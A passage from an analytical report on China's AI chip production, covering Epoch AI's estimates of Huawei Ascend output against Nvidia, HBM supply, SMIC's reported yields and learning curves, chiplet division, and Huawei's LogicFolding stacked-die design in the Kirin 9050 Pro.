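| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

By the same method, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore slightly under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

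Half of the total comes from the 950PR, and Epoch AI took that number from a press report of Huawei's plans. Instead of HBM, the 950PR uses something closer to the low-power memory in phones. It reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The lower speed matters less when a model is processing a user's question than when it is writing the answer, so Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for processing questions.

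Epoch AI bases its estimate for Chinese HBM on Wang and colleagues' figures for CXMT's wafers. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, and that XMC, a smaller Chinese company, adds a tenth as much as CXMT makes. It also assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor. Without these two timing assumptions, the estimate would be four times as high, at nearly a million 950DTs.

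The amount of smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the least certain part of Epoch AI's estimate, and Epoch calls its figure speculative. It looked at two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of supplying China, treated their unusually high revenue as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted that revenue into a quantity of memory at $15 per gigabyte.

The October report on CXMT suggests that 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too many. Those chips would need about 1.2 million stacks, allowing for packaging losses, and CXMT was planning only limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year. Most of the stacks would have had to be HBM3, which CXMT was still struggling to produce steadily in June. Even if Huawei made none of the 240,000 chips, its output would be 3.3% of Nvidia's.

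### Other forecasts

A year earlier, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, they expected 250,000 to 300,000. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei's decision to use it accounts for most of the difference between their forecast and Epoch AI's figure.

Huawei seems to have planned for less than Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million processors, which would require 3 million dies. Bloomberg reported in 2025, in a story carried by The Japan Times, that the company aimed to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026.

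In McGuire's middle case, from December 2025, Huawei makes a million AI chips in 2026 and reaches just under 3% of Nvidia's computing output. In his high case, it makes twice as many chips and reaches 4 to 5%. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites figures from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that put Huawei's output at only 1 to 2% of US production, which includes other American chip designers as well as Nvidia. All these estimates are in single digits, though they rely on some of the same research by SemiAnalysis.

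More optimistic forecasts mostly compare China's chip supply with its own demand. The research firm Bernstein, according to Forkast, expects Chinese chips to meet 55% of China's demand in 2027 and domestic capacity to exceed demand in 2028. Huawei could supply half the Chinese market and still produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because Nvidia sells to the rest of the world and China's purchases are comparatively small. Demand also depends on price and expected supply, so a Chinese company that plans its data centres around scarce, expensive chips will order fewer of them.

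*Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, disagrees more directly. It puts China one generation behind in HBM, with a chance to catch up in 2028, on the grounds that CXMT is shipping HBM3E equivalents in 2026. But the Reuters report describes samples and limited production, with most of the output unusable, so CXMT could be one generation behind in the memory it can make at all and still be much further behind in volume production.

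### How long memory stays the limit

Not everyone agrees that memory is now the main constraint. Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

The disagreement depends partly on which capacity estimate is right. At 20 processors per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 4,500 wafers a month. The 910Cs would take another 6,000 if SMIC made all their dies. If Huawei also needs 40 million phone chips a year, those would take another 10,400, at about 320 working chips per wafer. The total of about 21,000 wafers a month is less than half of Patel and colleagues' capacity estimate of 45,000, but more than Nikkei's. If Nikkei is right, Huawei is short of wafers as well as memory, and other chip designers are left with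 almost none.

For Huawei, Epoch AI expects memory to remain the tightest limit until about 2028. Counting only Chinese HBM, it breaks down Nvidia's lead like this:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's lead in total computing output | about 200 times | about 100 times |

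On this basis, Huawei makes around 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2028, when it reaches about a million H100-equivalents. The calculation leaves out the 950PR, although its memory may be Chinese too. Measured by memory bandwidth, again leaving out other sources of memory, Nvidia's lead falls from 71 times to 32 times.

The 2028 figures could be too high, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei never runs short of logic dies or packaging. But they could be too low if Huawei keeps smuggling HBM. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

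Huawei could also stretch its memory supply by using more logic silicon per gigabyte of memory in each processor. Each processor would then use more of SMIC's wafers, and the supply of logic silicon could become the limit again.

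## How experience raises yield over time

All these forecasts of Huawei's output depend on yields, which usually improve with practice. Irwin and Klenow (1994) write in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that as many as 90% of chips can fail early in a product's life, and that the failure rate can later drop below 10%. SMIC could therefore close part of the gap without buying more equipment.

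Engineers raise yield by repeatedly finding the fault that ruins the most dies, changing the step that causes it, and running more wafers to see whether the failures stop. Suppose four faults cause 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 fatal defects per square centimetre. A 137 mm² phone chip then yields 58%. Fixing the worst fault raises the yield to 76%, fixing the second raises it to 87%, and fixing the third to 93%. Each fix adds less than the one before, and the remaining faults are harder to find because they ruin fewer dies.

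### The learning curve

Economists usually describe this progress with a curve that links cost to experience:

cost per chip = C × Q^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Q is the number of chips the company has made so far, C is the cost of the first one, and b sets how fast the cost per chip falls. If b is 0.32, that cost falls by 20% each time Q doubles.

For years the usual estimate of the learning rate for chips was 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1974 magazine article and a Commerce Department study of average American prices between 1964 and 1975, which ignored other influences on prices. Their own estimates, based on quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992, average 20%. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) estimate about 22% from confidential data on contract chipmakers between 2004 and 2019.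 *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM makers, finds less learning after accounting for companies making several products at once, and finds that learning is fastest at the start of a product's life.

These rates describe cost, but yield accounts for much of the change. Irwin and Klenow cite an estimate that yield factors caused about 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982. If a wafer's cost stays the same and cost per chip falls only because yield rises, a 20% fall with each doubling of cumulative output means 25% more working chips per wafer. Doubling the yield then takes 8.6 times as much cumulative output, or 4.3 times at the old 28% rate. The curve can't hold indefinitely, because yield can't exceed 100%.

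### Learning from other companies

Irwin and Klenow found that a company learns three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, whether or not the rival is in the same country. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that makers of another type of memory chip also learned mostly from their own production, but also from that of other companies at home and abroad.

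A small producer can gain a lot from rivals' experience, even if that experience counts only a third as much as its own. Suppose a company makes 10% of the world's output. Its own production counts as 10 units of experience and everyone else's 90 units count as 30, for a total of 40. If it lost all access to what others learn, it would have only 10. With two fewer doublings of experience, its chips would be 56% more expensive at a 20% learning rate.

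Export controls block some, but not all, of the routes by which foreign knowledge reaches SMIC. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that knowledge crosses borders through equipment suppliers, joint research, foreign investment, the hiring of engineers, and customers who use several factories. They stress that companies and governments can deliberately close these routes. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

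The studies disagree about how much experience carries over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found a weak effect in only two of the seven generations they studied, while Gruber found an effect throughout his data. Goldberg and colleagues also found that a factory's experience with one process helps with its other processes. SMIC developed N+3 from N+2, so it probably kept a good part of what it had learned.

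### TSMC's 7 nm and Intel's 10 nm

Two processes show how differently learning can go without EUV. TSMC began volume production of its first 7 nm process, N7, in April 2018 with only immersion scanners. Apple and Huawei were selling phones with N7 chips by that autumn, and TSMC made its billionth 7 nm chip in the summer of 2020. An EUV version, N7+, followed in 2019, but Huawei was its only customer, according to the STEEL Team and colleagues.

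Intel planned to sell 10 nm chips, which are about as dense as N7, by around 2016. It postponed them to 2017, and in April 2018 it moved volume production to 2019 because of poor yields. Until then it shipped only small numbers of a two-core laptop chip with its graphics switched off. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors that some features took five or six patterning passes.

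The table compares the two processes with SMIC's. The N+2 dimensions are derived from the changes that the STEEL Team and colleagues measured between N+2 and N+3.

| | TSMC N7 | Intel 10 nm | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Tightest wire pitch | 40 nm | 36 nm | 40 nm | 32.5 nm |
| Patterning of those wires | double | quadruple | double | quadruple |
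| M1 wires for every two gates | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TSMC used quadruple patterning for N7's fins but spaced the wires just far enough apart for double patterning. It also moved in smaller steps. It had put a separate 10 nm process into production in 2017 and could apply much of that experience to N7. Intel tried to make its chips 2.7 times as dense in a single step. It used quadruple patterning for the wires, introduced cobalt in the lowest wiring layers, and placed contacts directly over the working part of the gate. When a factory changes that many things at once, its engineers have trouble telling which change is ruining the dies.

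N7 succeeded without EUV, so the lack of EUV can't be the main reason for SMIC's low yields on N+2, which is less dense and whose wires need no more than double patterning. Older scanners, weaker inspection, less outside help and less experience are better explanations. Governments have also restricted some of these things, so controls other than the one on EUV may still be responsible for the low yields.

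N+3 looks more like Intel's process, with quadruple-patterned wires, contacts over the gate and three M1 wires for every two gates. Its tightest wires are finer than Intel's. An EUV scanner could print those wires without quadruple patterning, so the lack of EUV scanners probably does lower N+3's yield.

Intel eventually solved its problems. By mid-2021 it was making more 10 nm wafers than 14 nm ones, and in 2023 it launched server processors built from four dies of about 400 mm² each, made on an improved version of the process, still without EUV. Quadruple patterning delayed good yields on large dies but didn't prevent them. But Intel had full access to the world's best inspection tools and to its suppliers' engineers, and SMIC doesn't have that access.

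### SMIC's reported yields

SMIC has never disclosed a yield for its 7 nm or denser processes, according to Asia Times. The public figures come from leaks, brokers and rumours.

In February 2024, the Financial Times put the yield for 7 nm chips at less than a third of TSMC's, without naming a product. Asia Times also relayed an analysts' estimate, reported by Reuters, of under 50%. The 30 to 40% often quoted for 5 nm was a forecast by a technology writer at Wccftech.

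Reuters published the first yield figures for named AI chips that November. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) gives them as 20% for the Ascend 910C and 50% for the older 910B. According to the chip-industry site Design & Reuse, a single source gave Reuters the 20% figure and blamed the low yield on older, stockpiled equipment. Reuters added that advanced chips need a yield above 70% to be commercially viable.

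Three months later the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier (quoted in Wccftech). Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, take the figure to refer to the 910C. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the higher yield made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60%, the usual level for similar chips. If the line was profitable at nearly 40%, Reuters' 70% threshold was too strict for a company whose customers had few alternatives.

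The one-third figure resurfaced in March 2025 for 5 nm-class wafers, and Lee and Li's *SiCarrier bets on DUV for 5nm chips as SMIC's yield stalls* cited it, but it was probably the old number repeated.

Brokers gave lower figures than the Financial Times. TechNode (2025) reported in May that Mizuho Securities estimated the 910C's yield at about 30%. Morgan Stanley put the 910B's yield at 30% for 2025 and expected it to reach 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. A user of the Chinese social network Weibo claimed 60 to 70% for SMIC's 5 nm process, but Wccftech notes that others rejected the claim. Tom's Hardware cites a late 2025 Bloomberg report of roughly 20% yield for the largest dies of Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that uses N+2.

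Reports from 2026 are vaguer. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) mentions reports that 7 nm yields were weighing on SMIC's profit margins. A Reuters article from March, published in Dawn as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), cites analysts who called the yields weak. For N+3, there is no reliable figure, only TechInsights' expectation of yield problems.

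### The same yields as defect densities

These percentages can't be compared directly, because a large die is far more likely to contain a defect than a small one. The table converts them to defect densities with the simple Poisson model. For the 910C, which joins two 910B dies, the conversion uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 665 mm² per die. It uses the Kirin 9030's die area of 140 mm² for the Weibo figure and assumes a die of 600 to 800 mm² for the Cambricon range.

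| Date | Product | Reported yield | Basis | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Huawei AI chips | 20% | Financial Times, two people | 0.24 |
| Nov 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% | Reuters, one source | 0.24 |
| Nov 2024 | Ascend 910B | 50% | Reuters | 0.10 |
| Feb 2025 | Huawei AI chips | nearly 40% | Financial Times, two people | 0.14 |
| May 2025 | Ascend 910C | 30% | Mizuho estimate | 0.18 |
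| 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% | Morgan Stanley estimate | 0.18 |
| 2025 | 5 nm-class chips | 60–70% | Weibo rumour | 0.25–0.36 |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | 20% | Bloomberg | 0.20–0.27 |

The rumoured 60 to 70% yield is for a phone-sized die, so it implies about twice the defect density of the Ascend's 40% yield on a larger die. Allowing for clustered defects would raise the densities for the Ascend chips by 20 to 50%. The example defect density for a 7 nm factory with better tools is 0.09.

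The two Reuters figures seem to conflict, since the 910B and the 910C use the same die. They are consistent if the 910C's figure counts finished processors. If 50% of dies work and the factory pairs them without testing them first, both dies work in 25% of pairs. With a packaging yield of 80%, 20% of the finished processors work. Chipmakers normally test dies before joining them, so the match may be a coincidence. Another possible explanation is that Huawei sells 910Bs with some cores switched off.

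Many 910C dies came from TSMC, so the rise in yield from 20% to 40% could partly reflect better packaging or a different mix of dies rather than anything SMIC learned.

The 2024 claim that SMIC gets a third of TSMC's yield also depends on die size. At 0.09 defects per square centimetre, a 665 mm² die yields 55%, and a third of that is 18%, close to the early Ascend figures. A phone chip yields 88% at the same density, and a third of that is 29%. But a process that yielded only 29% on phone chips would produce fewer than one working Ascend die in 300, so the claim, if accurate, must have been about large dies.

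Together, the reports suggest that N+2 had between one and three times as many defects as a mature 7 nm process in 2024 and 2025, but they are weak evidence of rapid improvement. On the 20% learning curve, yield can double in a year only if cumulative output grows more than eightfold. That is possible for the Ascend die, which SMIC had barely begun to make, but not for N+2 as a whole, because SMIC had been making phone chips on it since 2023. For yield to rise from 30% to 70%, as Morgan Stanley forecasts, cumulative output would have to grow about 14-fold. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to less than double between the end of 2025 and 2027, so SMIC would have to learn faster than the historical average to meet the forecast.

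### What slows SMIC down

SMIC has had far less practice than TSMC. Huawei had shipped 100 million Kirin chips since 2023, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei LogicFolding* (2026), published in October. At about 320 working chips per wafer, that is roughly 310,000 wafers in three years. TSMC made ten times as many 7 nm chips in just over two years. On the 20% curve, a chipmaker with a tenth of the experience has costs about twice as high. The true difference is smaller, because SMIC also makes AI chips and has learned something from others.

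Each round of finding and fixing faults also takes longer when a process has more steps, and engineers without good inspection tools may spend a round fixing the wrong fault. Mixing equipment from different makers adds work because two etching machines rarely cut in exactly the same way, so a recipe that works on one needs adjusting on the other. For this reason, Intel had a policy called Copy Exactly, under which its factories used the same machines and settings.

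SMIC has also lost outside help. After the October 2022 rules, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had to withdraw their American staff from advanced factories in China, including SMIC's, according to the journal American Affairs. Toolmakers' engineers work with many chipmakers, so they know which problems others have already solved. Patel and colleagues credit Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron with teaching CXMT, the memory maker, some of its process steps.

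### What speeds it up

Demand for SMIC's advanced chips is practically guaranteed. Chinese AI chip designers can't use TSMC's advanced processes, and *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls them a captive market for SMIC. A buyer at a Chinese technology company says in the Financial Times' *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls* (June 2026) that almost every Chinese AI chipmaker has sold out. An ordinary contract chipmaker with poor yields would lose customers and have fewer wafers to learn from, but SMIC can keep its lines full and raise prices. Fifteen chip designers are competing for its 7 nm capacity, according to Liang and Li, although each new design brings its own faults for the engineers to find.

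Phone chips gave SMIC a product it could sell while it was still learning to make AI processors. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, half of the 137 mm² phone dies work, but fewer than 4% of the 665 mm² AI dies do.

Experienced staff can save a factory years of trial and error. Liang Mong Song, who became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017, had been a senior research manager at TSMC. Knowledge has also passed between chipmakers illegally. Taipei Times (2023) reports that a California court found in 2009 that SMIC had improperly used TSMC's trade secrets.

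The Chinese government also pushes companies to share what they know. In March 2023 it reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, with Huawei effectively in charge, according to CSIS, an American think tank. Patel and colleagues expect Huawei's own factories and SMIC to work together on raising yields.

### From SMIC to Hua Hong

China's second-largest chipmaker, Hua Hong, is the clearest case of know-how spreading. Reuters reported in March 2026 that its subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at a Shanghai plant that had previously made 22 and 28 nm chips. Huawei was working with Huali on the process, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker close to Huawei, had supported the research. Huali planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year, and the AI chip designer Biren was already using the line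 for a prototype.

Reuters couldn't establish how Hua Hong had acquired the technology. The STEEL Team and colleagues say SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. They don't say how they know, and neither company has confirmed it, but a license would explain how Huali got this far after starting its 7 nm research only in 2025.

A licence gives Hua Hong recipes, but Hua Hong still has to make them work on its own machines. IBM managed such transfers well in the early 1980s. Its engineers, quoted by Irwin and Klenow, regularly compared why memory chips failed at a German and an American plant, and raised yields at both. SMIC has less reason to help Hua Hong, a competitor.

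Splitting production between two companies can also slow learning. If each makes half the wafers and learns a third as much from the other's work as from its own, each has only two-thirds of the experience that a single company making them all would have. On the 20% curve, that makes chips 14% more expensive. China still gains if Hua Hong's wafers are ones that SMIC had no room to make.

The transfer also makes the controls harder to enforce, because they have to cover more factories. According to DIGITIMES, by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had sent several major toolmakers letters aimed at Hua Hong's 7 nm work.

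### Where learning stops helping

Halving the defect density helps enormously at first and very little later, as these Poisson yields show.

| Defects per cm² | 137 mm² die | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 58% | 20% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 76% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 82% | 72% |

For a 400 mm² die, the size used in Huawei's Ascend 950, the first halving of defect density more than doubles output. Once the density reaches 0.05, removing every remaining defect would add only 22%. Phone chips reach the point of small gains much sooner.

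Engineers can correct a scanner's regular alignment errors, but not the random ones that differ from one exposure to the next. If the random errors are too large for N+3's vias and cuts, only a better machine or a looser layout will help.

A higher yield also doesn't shorten the process. Even if SMIC scrapped no more dies than TSMC, an N+3 wafer would still cost more to process than an N6 wafer and take more scanner time.

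SMIC also has to restart parts of the loop whenever it moves to a denser process, because some alignment errors that are harmless today would ruin chips with tighter layers.

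## Smaller dies and stacked logic

Huawei can choose how to divide a processor into dies, though it can't itself lower SMIC's defect density or print finer lines. For the Ascend 950 it made the dies smaller, and for its 2026 flagship phone chip it bonded one die on top of another.

### Dividing a processor

Between the Ascend 910C and the 950, Huawei cut each of the two logic dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm². At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, each wafer provides 2.2 times as much working logic silicon, but each 950 has 40% less of it than a 910C. The area for arithmetic may have shrunk by less than 40%. Epoch AI describes a purported image of the 950PR that seems to show separate input and output dies beside the two compute dies, which would free space on the compute dies for arithmetic.

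Huawei could divide its processors into more, smaller dies, but each die needs extra circuits to communicate with its neighbours. Signals between dies also travel more slowly and use more energy than signals within one. The packaging plant has to mount every die successfully, usually on an interposer, a slab of silicon with copper wiring.

Suppose a processor needs 800 mm² of logic, splitting it into smaller dies adds 10% to the area, and the plant successfully mounts 98% of tested dies. The table gives finished processors per wafer, before any losses from adding memory, at Epoch AI's defect density and at the example density for a factory with better tools.

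| Logic dies | Size of each | At 0.26 defects per cm² | At 0.09 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 mm² | 8 | 31 |
| 2 | 440 mm² | 20 | 42 |
| 4 | 220 mm² | 36 | 52 |
| 8 | 110 mm² | 46 | 56 |
| 16 | 55 mm² | 47 | 51 |

When each processor is one large die, the better factory makes four times as many processors per wafer as the worse one. With two dies per processor it makes twice as many, and with eight, 1.2 times. Smaller dies can therefore remove much of the disadvantage that lower yield causes at the same density. The gains stop at around eight dies, when 15% of packages fail. A failed package can also ruin the HBM inside it, which would hurt Huawei even more than losing the logic dies.

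Adding more silicon to each package makes it harder for Huawei to close the gap to the frontier, because Nvidia does the same with better dies. Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the process to become only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. TSMC's packages are growing too, and the largest will hold 14 times the area of a full-size die in 2028, up from 5.5 times in 2026.

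### How LogicFolding works

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic vertically. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's chip business, presents this in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) as part of "τ scaling", where τ (tau) is the time a system takes to move and process data. Tingbo He argues that smaller transistors were always a means of saving time, so a company that can't shrink them should look for other ways to save it. The STEEL Team and colleagues note that the rest of the industry calls this approach system-technology co-optimization.

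LogicFolding is the part of the plan that affects the logic die. In an ordinary chip, a signal may have to cross a long stretch of wire between two gates, and the slowest such path limits the clock speed. Folding puts the two gates above one another:

1. Designers divide a block of logic between two dies, so that gates on the slowest paths end up close together vertically.
2. The factory makes the two dies separately, each with its own transistors and wiring.
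3. It polishes both surfaces flat, leaving tiny copper pads surrounded by insulator.
4. A bonding machine aligns the two surfaces face to face and presses them together. The insulator sticks first, and heat then joins each copper pad to the one opposite.
5. Vertical copper connections through the lower die, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), bring power and signals up from the package.

Step 4 is called hybrid bonding because it joins both the insulator and the metal. HBM makers usually join their dies with solder bumps, which are too large and too far apart for this purpose.

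The pads on Huawei's 2026 chip are 1.5 micrometres apart. The equivalent spacing is 6 micrometres for TSMC and 9 for Intel, according to gentic.news's summary of an analysis by SemiAnalysis. At Huawei's spacing, a square millimetre holds about 440,000 connections. The whole chip would have 54 million, close to the figure of around 50 million in TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026). Only 10 to 15% of the connections carry signals. Huawei plans to reduce the spacing to 1 micrometre in 2027 and later to 0.72, about the pitch of the top wiring layer. At that pitch, wires would no longer have to fan out to reach the pads, according to He's paper.

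### What the teardowns found

Huawei introduced the folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, with its Mate XT 2 folding phone in September 2026, as TechNode (2026) reported. The Mate 90 series followed. Photographs of the opened chip by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights, reported in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), show two dies of the same size, about 121 mm² each.

A second teardown, by the Chinese reviewers Geekerwan, found a compute die stacked on a die that holds cache (fast on-chip memory) and input and output circuits. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* lists the processes as N+3 for the upper die and N+2 for the lower, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. About 80,000 TSVs pass through the lower die, and keeping circuits away from them takes up roughly 8% of that die's usable area.

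The name LogicFolding therefore slightly overstates how much logic is stacked. AMD already sells processors with a cache die bonded to a compute die, and Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asks how much logic Huawei has really stacked. Huawei goes further than AMD because each major block spans both dies. In the fastest processor core, for example, most of the arithmetic circuits are on the top die, and the core's caches are directly beneath the circuits that read from them. But He's paper describes the first version as deliberately conservative, with folding only along certain critical paths.

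### Density per footprint

Huawei reports that density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, an increase of 54%. It uses a simple formula for density:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

With N+3's gate pitch of 57 nm and cell height of 228 nm, the formula gives 154 million, close to Huawei's starting figure. The standard method used earlier gives 113 million for the same process. Scaling the folded chip's 238 million down by the same ratio gives about 174 million, so Huawei's 238 million does not show that it has caught up with TSMC's N3P, at 224 million.

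Huawei also counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. When the area of both dies is included, Huawei's formula gives a density of 119 million transistors per mm², 23% lower than on the previous chip. The new chip has 241 mm² of silicon in total, 72% more than the previous chip's single die of about 140 mm², but only about 32% more transistors on Huawei's figures.

This method also raises other companies' figures. The STEEL Team and colleagues applied it to AMD's MI450X, an AI chip that stacks a die from TSMC's N2 process on one from N3P, and got 460 million, compared with 295 million for Huawei's 2031 target. Huawei calls that target equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, but Epoch AI expects such a chip to be less power-efficient, have a lower yield and cost more than a true single-layer 1.4 nm chip.

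### Speed and power

Huawei's other headline results are 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed for the fastest cores. As Epoch AI points out, customers can't have both at once. Huawei measured the power saving by running the new core at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts, settings at which it says they perform equally. It measured the higher clock speed, 3.1 GHz, at the full 1.1 volts.

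Those settings alone would reduce power by 39%, based on the formula for switching power. Folding helps because shorter wires let the core reach a given speed at a lower voltage. However, the old core would also have needed less than 1.1 volts at 2.5 GHz, so Huawei's comparison overstates the new core's advantage.

Geekerwan's tests are better evidence because they compare the cores at the same clock speed. According to 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026), power fell by more than 30%, with no new process generation and no major redesign of the cores. The same article gives these scores from the Geekbench 7 benchmark:

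| Chip | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro (2023) | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Apple A19 Pro | 3,421 | 10,099 |

A single core is 14% faster than before, about the same as the increase in clock speed. The phone's software limited the clock speed during the test, and 快科技 estimates that the true performance is 10 to 15% higher. Even then, a single core would be well behind Apple's from 2023. The investment firm Bernstein, quoted by IT之家, estimates that Huawei's lag behind Apple has shrunk from four years to three, which fits the multi-core scores much better than the single-core ones.

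The largest power saving, 66%, is in the NPU, the part of the chip that runs AI models. It does as much work per second as before at a 63% lower clock speed, so it must do 2.7 times as much work in each clock cycle, presumably with many more arithmetic units. Lowering the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts accounts for 58 percentage points of the saving, and shorter wires may explain much of the rest. Stacking made room for the extra units, but using more silicon to save power suits a phone better than an AI processor.

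### Paying for two wafers

As with HBM, a factory loses far fewer stacks if it tests the dies before bonding them. In the simple Poisson model, a two-die stack bonded without testing has the same yield as one flat die with twice the area, so stacking alone doesn't improve yield. The table compares the two methods, assuming perfect bonding and Epoch AI's defect density for both layers.

| Size of each die | Yield of one die | Stacks from two wafers, untested | Stacks from two wafers, tested first |
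|---|---|---|---|
| 121 mm² | 73% | 280 | 384 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 18 | 51 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1 | 8 |

At $10,000 a wafer, the silicon in an untested phone stack costs about $71, compared with $32 for the earlier 140 mm² chip. The difference is probably smaller, since the lower die uses an older process and its cache can include spare cells. A buyer of an expensive phone can absorb the extra cost, but SMIC also needs the capacity to produce more wafers. On these assumptions, a million folded chips take about 7,100 wafers instead of 3,200. Huawei uses the folded chips only in the top Mate 90 models and puts Kirin 9030 and 9035 chips in the others, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). It may do this because yield is low or because it wants to give its expensive phones a distinctive feature.

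Epoch AI's yield figure of about 1% for two stacked 800 mm² dies assumes that the factory neither tests the dies before stacking nor sells stacks with faulty cores. Testing alone would raise output eightfold, and selling stacks with some faulty cores would help even more. The die in the earlier example has 32 cores and 160 mm² of shared circuitry. If both layers had that layout, each core spanned both layers, and the maker accepted as few as 28 working cores, about 35% of untested stacks would be sellable.

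Even with testing, stacking has no yield advantage over placing dies side by side. Two wafers of 400 mm² dies provide 51 tested pairs either way. Stacking shortens the wires and reduces the footprint, but it makes assembly harder.

He's paper claims a yield of nearly 100% "with smart redundancy", but this seems to refer to the connections rather than to finished chips. Fewer than 100 TSVs in a million fail, and the paper gives a repair rate of 99.9%. At the maximum failure rate, a chip with 80,000 TSVs would average eight faulty ones, so almost no chip would work without spares. If spares fix 99.9% of the faults, more than 99% of chips survive.

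### Which bonding tools China can buy

Whether Huawei can test dies first depends partly on its bonding machines. Wafer-to-wafer bonders join two whole wafers before they are cut, so bad dies end up attached to good ones. Die-to-wafer bonders place individual dies, so the factory can choose which ones to bond. In TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University says Huawei has given priority to wafer-to-wafer bonding. The two equal dies in the Kirin fit that account.

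Yang attributes the choice to strict American, Dutch and Japanese controls on die-to-wafer machines, but Epoch AI lists both die-to-wafer and wafer-to-wafer machines as uncontrolled. Sales figures weakly support Epoch AI. China's share of revenue at Besi, the leading maker of die-to-wafer hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, but Besi also sells other packaging machines. Wafer-to-wafer machines come mainly from EV Group of Austria, which publishes no accounts.

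Epoch AI also lists polishing and dicing tools as available. The controls apply more to the tools that make through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections through a die. They cover the machines that line and fill the holes for these connections. They also cover etching tools from the American company Lam Research, but not those from Tokyo Electron. The controls could become a bigger obstacle with three layers, because the middle die needs dense TSVs.

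China also has its own suppliers. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Yang says Naura and Piotech can supply tools for Huawei's 1.5-micrometre spacing. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips, although these run cooler than logic chips and tolerate more defects.

### From phones to AI processors

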